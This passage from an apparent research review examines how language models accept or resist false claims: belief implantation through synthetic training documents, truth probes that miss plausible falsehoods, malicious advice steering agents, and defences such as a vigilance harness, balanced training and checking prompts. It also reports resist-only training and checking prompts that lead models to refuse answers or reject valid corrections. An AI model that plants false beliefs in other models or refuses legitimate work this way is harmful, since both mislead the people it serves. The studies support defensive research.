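| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest model favoured the correct answer by 59 to 41 when the errors were random, but no model favoured it when the errors followed a consistent false rule. Some figures were slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. The very low figures for small models with random errors don't show a preference for falsehood, because small models spread probability over answers they never saw. Even a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct answers scored just 64.1%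 on a similar measure.

Coherent errors can get past whatever filtering training does. A model can't learn to predict random errors, because they disagree with one another, but if the errors all follow one false rule, it can learn that rule as easily as the true one. The models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

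The result of a separate test doesn't fit. In the largest model, the correct answer kept a 55.6% share against a single false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. The paper's first version claimed that more complicated false systems do worse against the truth, but Krestnikov withdrew the claim after finding that the usual test had produced the effect.

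Krestnikov replaced the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs either at random or with one consistent substitution, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models preferred the true paragraph to its altered version 69.5% to 71.5% of the time after random replacement and 45.9% to 48.7% of the time after consistent replacement. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from the random-replacement result. A paragraph has about eight names to replace, which allows so many false versions that even a model with no preference for truth would pick the true paragraph in almost every comparison. Only the result for consistent replacement is informative, and it agrees with the mathematics.

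Krestnikov repeated the mathematics test on models with up to about 3 billion parameters. When the errors were unpredictable, the correct answer scored 54.5% to 56.8%. When the error depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern a model can learn, the correct answer fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. The drop may reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than a shift towards the false one, since the correct answer was still more probable than the error the rule selected.

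These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the evidence comes from one kind of formal mathematics. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The models were also trained from scratch, so the false rule contradicted nothing else they had learned, whereas a large model that reads a false claim has already learned a great deal about the world.

### False facts implanted in a large model

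In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model with that prior knowledge is trained on false text. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, a model wrote a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, then thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers set in that world. Slocum and colleagues then trained Llama further on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

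The facts fell into four groups by plausibility. Some concerned events after Llama's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were false versions of earlier events, such as a claim that a golfer refused a contract. A third group contained technical errors that sound reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The last group contained claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

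Models mostly treated the implanted facts like real ones, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model taught that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F used 450 °F when it wrote code for an oven. Models kept to most such claims when a prompt told them they had been trained on something false, and when another model argued against the claims for four turns. Making Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, hardly reduced its acceptance of the claims. Varied training documents implanted claims more effectively than rewordings of the same description.

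Models held claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. The model taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Thousands of documents that agreed with one another therefore did not fully displace what the model had already learned about gravity. Krestnikov's models could not show this effect of plausibility because they had nothing to compare the false rule against.

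Slocum and colleagues also put the false facts into a prompt, without extra training. For each fact, they had Claude write 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible and used the best one. Llama then applied the false facts to related tasks about as readily as after training, but it often abandoned them when questioned or told to answer from common sense. An ordinary truth probe still classified most of the prompted claims as true, so relying on it alone would have led the researchers to conclude that the prompt had changed Llama's beliefs.

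They also built a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and looked for a single signal that separated true from false across all of them. The probe caught most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. This kind of probe could not distinguish these plausible falsehoods from real knowledge.

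Slocum and colleagues note that even if a probe catches a false fact, the model may still believe it. They found that the stricter probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. The generated training documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected their style.

### A false fact in the prompt, read from the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, examined more directly what a model registers when its prompt contains a falsehood. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked slot before each document. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in that slot as its own knowledge.

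Fouilhé and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to translate activations in the middle layers into words, and counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it was empty. In the specially trained model, they appeared no more often with a false fact than with a true one.

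Because the original model seldom wrote as if the false fact were true, Sutradhar and Roger measured it while it processed text written by the trained model, which states the fact confidently and often invents support for it. The measurement still picked up words for falsehood, so a model of this size can register a fluent text as false. The researchers did not test whether changing these signals would change the model's answers. The signals may therefore have little influence on what the model says when a prompt urges it to agree.

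The low count in the trained model is weaker evidence, because the method detects only a list of words and a model could represent doubt in some other way. In a later version, Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for never mentioning that a fact came from the prompt, and they warn that this makes their behavioural tests harder to trust.

Plausibility also affected how well the training worked. Most facts that contradicted basic knowledge remained hard to implant, and the model gave up its claims under pressure more readily than models trained on one fact at a time. The model had no contrary knowledge of events after its training data ended, but it tended to attribute facts about them to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and they expect that more capable models could more easily detect conflicts with their own knowledge.

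## Attempts to make models weigh contrary evidence better

Some models accept a false claim even though they have information that counts against it, so it should be possible to improve their answers without teaching them any facts. A method that does this also shows what the models could already distinguish. Researchers have tried comparing a model's own probabilities, splitting one decision across several prompts, adding training and rewording instructions. Any of these methods can fail by making a model stubborn, so the test is whether the model becomes more selective about which evidence it accepts.

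### Comparing two probabilities

On ClashEval, their test with altered documents, Wu and colleagues tried a correction that uses only the token probabilities a model already produces. The model answers each question once without the document and once with it, and they average the token probabilities of each answer. If the answer given without the document has the higher average, they keep it. Otherwise they use the answer given with the document.

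This comparison favours the document, because models are nearly always confident when they can copy an answer from a text, while their probabilities without a document are spread much more evenly. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared percentiles, which show how each probability ranks among those of the model's other answers of the same kind.

Suppose a model gives a maximum dose of 30 mg with an average probability of 0.85. After reading a page that gives 45 mg, it answers 45 mg with a probability of 0.95. Comparing the raw probabilities favors 45 mg. But 0.85 might be higher than the probabilities of 80% of the model's answers without a document, while 0.95 is higher than those of only 30% of its answers with one. Comparing the percentiles then favors 30 mg.

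| Model | Method | Accuracy | Adopted a wrong document | Kept a wrong prior answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No correction | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | Raw probabilities | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | Percentiles | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3 | No correction | 50.0% | 26.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3 | Percentiles | 64.9% | 11.1% | 18.8% |

The bias rates in the last two columns apparently need doubling, like the paper's other bias rates. The doubled rates show that GPT-4o followed about 21% of wrong documents with the percentile method, down from 61%, but kept its own wrong answer 17% of the time when the document was right, up from 4%. Its selectivity was therefore between 51 and 62 points, up from about 30. Llama-3's selectivity rose only from 26 points to between 30 and 40. It also rejected many more good documents, so a large part of its change was a greater tendency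 to reject documents whether they were right or wrong.

A control supports the result for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues replaced randomly chosen answers from the model with its prior answers, until it kept wrong prior answers as often as it did with the percentile method. Accuracy was then 57.5%, lower than with no correction. GPT-4o's probabilities therefore contained information about which answer was right, and its ordinary answers reflected that information poorly.

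The test weights the two kinds of disagreement equally, which favours methods that rely more on the model's own answers. On these figures, the correction would lower GPT-4o's accuracy if the document were right in more than roughly three quarters of disagreements, which may well be normal with a good search engine and an ageing model. The method also needs access to token probabilities and a set of earlier answers for calculating the percentiles.

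### Rating the advice separately

Robinson and colleagues tested whether the six models misled by malicious advice could tell good advice from bad. The adviser, GPT-5, had the right solution and wrote a message at every step. The models rated the recommended action from −1 (works against the task) to 1 (ideal). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious recommendations and +0.54 for helpful ones, and all six models distinguished the two. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but still trusted it naively.

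They then built a "vigilance harness", a program that splits the decision into three prompts. The first extracts the recommended action from the adviser's message. The second has the model rate that action without seeing the message, so persuasive wording cannot affect the rating. The third has the model choose an action without any advice. The program keeps a running estimate of trust in the adviser, starting at 0.5, and updates it after each rating with a damped form of Bayes' rule. It follows the adviser over the model's own choice only when this estimate exceeds the model's usual success rate on the task, about 0.7.

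This threshold is hard to reach. After a first positive rating *v*, trust is 0.5 + 0.25*v*², so a perfect rating raises it only to 0.75, and a rating below about 0.89 leaves it under 0.7. Choosing a second-hand listing or a code patch takes a single decision, so the adviser gets only one rating.

| Condition | Solved with malicious advice | Solved with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
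| Warning that advice may be manipulative | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness removed most of the harm from bad advice, but also most of the benefit from good advice. Models solved 71.2% of the tasks with no adviser. Good advice raised that by 2.7 points with the harness and by 19.9 points without it. If good and bad advice were equally common, models with the harness would solve about 70% of tasks, no more than if they ignored advice. If more than two thirds of the advice were good, models without the harness would do best.

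A looser threshold works better on some tasks. When Robinson and colleagues set it at 0.5, so that any positive first rating was enough, the models solved every code task with helpful advice, 55% with malicious advice and 67% with no advice. On the listings, they solved 93%, 58% and 68% respectively. The models accepted good advice selectively on both kinds of task. At the same setting, they solved only 33% of web navigation tasks even with helpful advice. They rated the right links there at just +0.05 on average, perhaps because nearly every site looked dangerous. There were only four navigation tasks and ten of each of the others, so the exact figures are uncertain. Solve rates also don't separate advice that corrects a mistake from advice that confirms a right choice, so measuring selectivity exactly would require knowing what the model would have chosen without advice at each decision.

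### Training to resist and to accept

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions. Each model wrote several alternative replies at every turn, so the dialogue branched. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus all the points of the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies, using a balanced set of examples of resisting and accepting persuasion. For comparison, they trained other copies only to resist or only to accept.

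*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended this to academic and safety questions. Over three turns, a user argued for a right or wrong answer with appeals such as evidence, logic or emotion, or just repeated it. The same templates produced the appeals for right and wrong answers, which removes most differences in polish. In the two GPT models tested, appeals to evidence raised acceptance of right answers by 7.7 points over plain repetition and acceptance of wrong ones by 8.7, so the added evidence did not make these models more selective.

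The table combines the two studies. Its selectivity figures are calculated from the published rates, and any change from a right answer counts as giving way.

| Model and questions | Training | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, trivia | None added | 45.5% | 61.5% | 16 |
| | Resist only | 49.3% | 13.7% | −36 |
| | Balanced | 19.6% | 68.7% | 49 |
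| Llama-3.1-8B, academic | None added | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2 |
| | Resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 8 |
| | Balanced | 73.5% | 89.4% | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | None added | 94.2% | 71.7% | −23 |
| | Resist only | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1 |
| | Balanced | 14.0% | 70.3% | 56 |

Balanced training clearly raised selectivity on the trivia and safety questions. The gain on the academic questions is doubtful, because d′, which allows for a general change in readiness to agree, rose only from about 0.4 to 0.6. The safety result may be partly due to the material, because the right answer to a safety question is the safe one, which a model can learn to recognise by its content. The training also raised the model's accuracy on the safety questions before any challenge from 72% to 89%, which left only about 50 questions on which it could accept a correction. In the trivia test, the disputed answer came from an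 earlier dialogue between smaller models, so the rates partly reflect what the 70-billion-parameter model knew.

Training a model only to resist challenges can fail in ways that tests containing only false challenges would miss. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked models "Are you sure?", the untrained 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 33 points and the resist-only version's by 0.4. But the resist-only version had started at 43.9%, compared with 73.1% for the untrained model, because in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer. *Resist and Update* (2026) reports a clearer failure, in which a resist-only model withstood every pressure phrase it had not seen before but accepted only 1% of valid updates. An alternative that constrains the model with a reference instead of retraining it resisted 92% of the pressure and accepted all valid updates.

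A simple statistical model correctly predicted 96% of the 8-billion-parameter model's decisions on whether to switch answers after balanced training. It relied almost entirely on the probabilities the trained model gave to its first answer and to the alternative. How confident the speakers sounded made no significant difference. These probabilities are close to the signal that the ClashEval correction uses, and a reader who tracked the truth would use them too. Relying on them does not protect the model from a falsehood it already finds plausible, such as the 45 mg misprint.

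Training can also address contrary evidence from documents instead of speakers. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) rewards a model for answering questions with and without retrieved text, so that it learns when each works better. The paper reports a 22.89% improvement over earlier methods on false documents and no loss on accurate ones. The second result is encouraging, but many accurate documents only confirm what the model knows. It would be more informative to measure how often the model accepts documents that correct a wrong answer.

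### Asking the model to check

The simplest method is to tell the model to check the text, but this can backfire. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) had a model write a true and a false passage of matching length for each of 3,629 questions about news events. The baseline prompt told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge and, if the two conflicted, to give the answer they believed. The "Verify" prompt told models to check whether the passage was sufficient, relevant and consistent, and to use it as the primary basis for the answer. The table covers events from before the models' training data ended.

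| Model | Adopted the false answer: baseline | Adopted the false answer: Verify | Right with a true passage: baseline | Right with a true passage: Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |

Verify made the models worse on both true and false passages. On true passages, they lost points mostly by declining to answer. On false ones, the check covered mainly coherence and relevance, which a well-written false passage has. The instruction to prefer the passage probably hurt more than the check, though. On 902 later questions, o4-mini adopted the false answer 82.3% of the time with the baseline prompt, 97.3% when told to prefer the passage without checking it, and 95.6% with Verify. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison is not exact.

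Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge. It restored 546 of the 552 right answers that GPT-5.1 had lost with Verify, and the five models' accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of the baseline. This looks like better selectivity, whereas the system prompts that Basta and colleagues tested mostly lowered both acceptance rates. DeepSeek-V3 could answer only 41% of the questions unaided, so at least 36 of its 77 points with true passages came from using the text, and it kept nearly all of them under this prompt. It probably had no answer of its own to many of those questions, so accuracy on questions that it first answered wrongly would be a harder test.

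The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering helps. In Lai and Huang's tests, o4-mini, a reasoning model run at its high setting, still had the largest rise in false answers under Verify. *Reasoning or Rambling?* found that thinking generally made models harder to persuade, but the clearest result concerns questions they had first answered correctly, so thinking may have made them more stubborn rather than better at weighing evidence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off. The models responded to whether a source sounded methodical but treated specious numbers much like plausible ones, and thinking did not correct this.

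Reasoning can also carry an error forward. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models accurately identified unhelpful thoughts when asked, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models passages that contradicted one another. The models showed some internal signs of detecting the conflict but still favoured the earlier evidence. These findings are consistent with the practice of judging a claim in a separate prompt, as the vigilance harness does. Kim and Khashabi likewise advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the dispute as an evaluation task. In their tests, though, having models judge two answers side by side raised selectivity only slightly.

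### When the supplied text should win

A good document can supply facts that a model lacks. GPT-4o could answer few of the ClashEval news questions unaided, but it answered 97.1% of them with the right document. The six models that Lai and Huang tested could answer only 1.3% to 10.0% of questions unaided when the events happened after their training data ended. A model that knows so little about an event has almost nothing to weigh against a well-written false passage, and believing the passage may be reasonable if most passages are true. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted fewer false answers on these events under Verify, but nearly all of the improvement came from declining to answer, and it withheld 290 answers that it had got right from true passages.

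Facts that have changed since training ended are harder to handle than new ones, because the model already has an answer and may assign it a high probability. If a country has replaced its prime minister, for example, the model may still give the old name. The percentile correction and the rule that a model's own knowledge comes first would both tend to keep the old name. A date on the document would help, as would a model that could identify which facts tend to change.

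Private facts are different. If a company's handbook sets a notice period of five weeks and the model would have guessed four, the model should use the handbook's figure, because the company decides its own rules. It hardly matters how common five weeks is elsewhere. The main doubt is whether the text really comes from the company, and the model's general knowledge is little help in judging that.

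In fiction and hypothetical tasks, the text need not be true. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also lists new tasks and adapting to a user among the reasons models need context. According to Lai and Huang, the earlier benchmark FaithEval rewards models for following a stated premise even when it contradicts the real world, whereas their own benchmark counts a planted false answer as an error wherever it appears. Some models give the context too little weight. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers changed the rules of the puzzle game Baba Is You to contradict familiar physics, but language models kept acting on the familiar rules. It also cites work in which reasoning models overrode explicit instructions in favour of familiar patterns. Training a model to rely on its own knowledge could make both problems worse.

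Selectivity tests contain only claims about the real world, so they can't detect this drawback. An experimenter could present the same false claim twice, once as a fact on a web page and once as the premise of a story. A model that handled both well would reject the claim in the first case and reason from it in the second.
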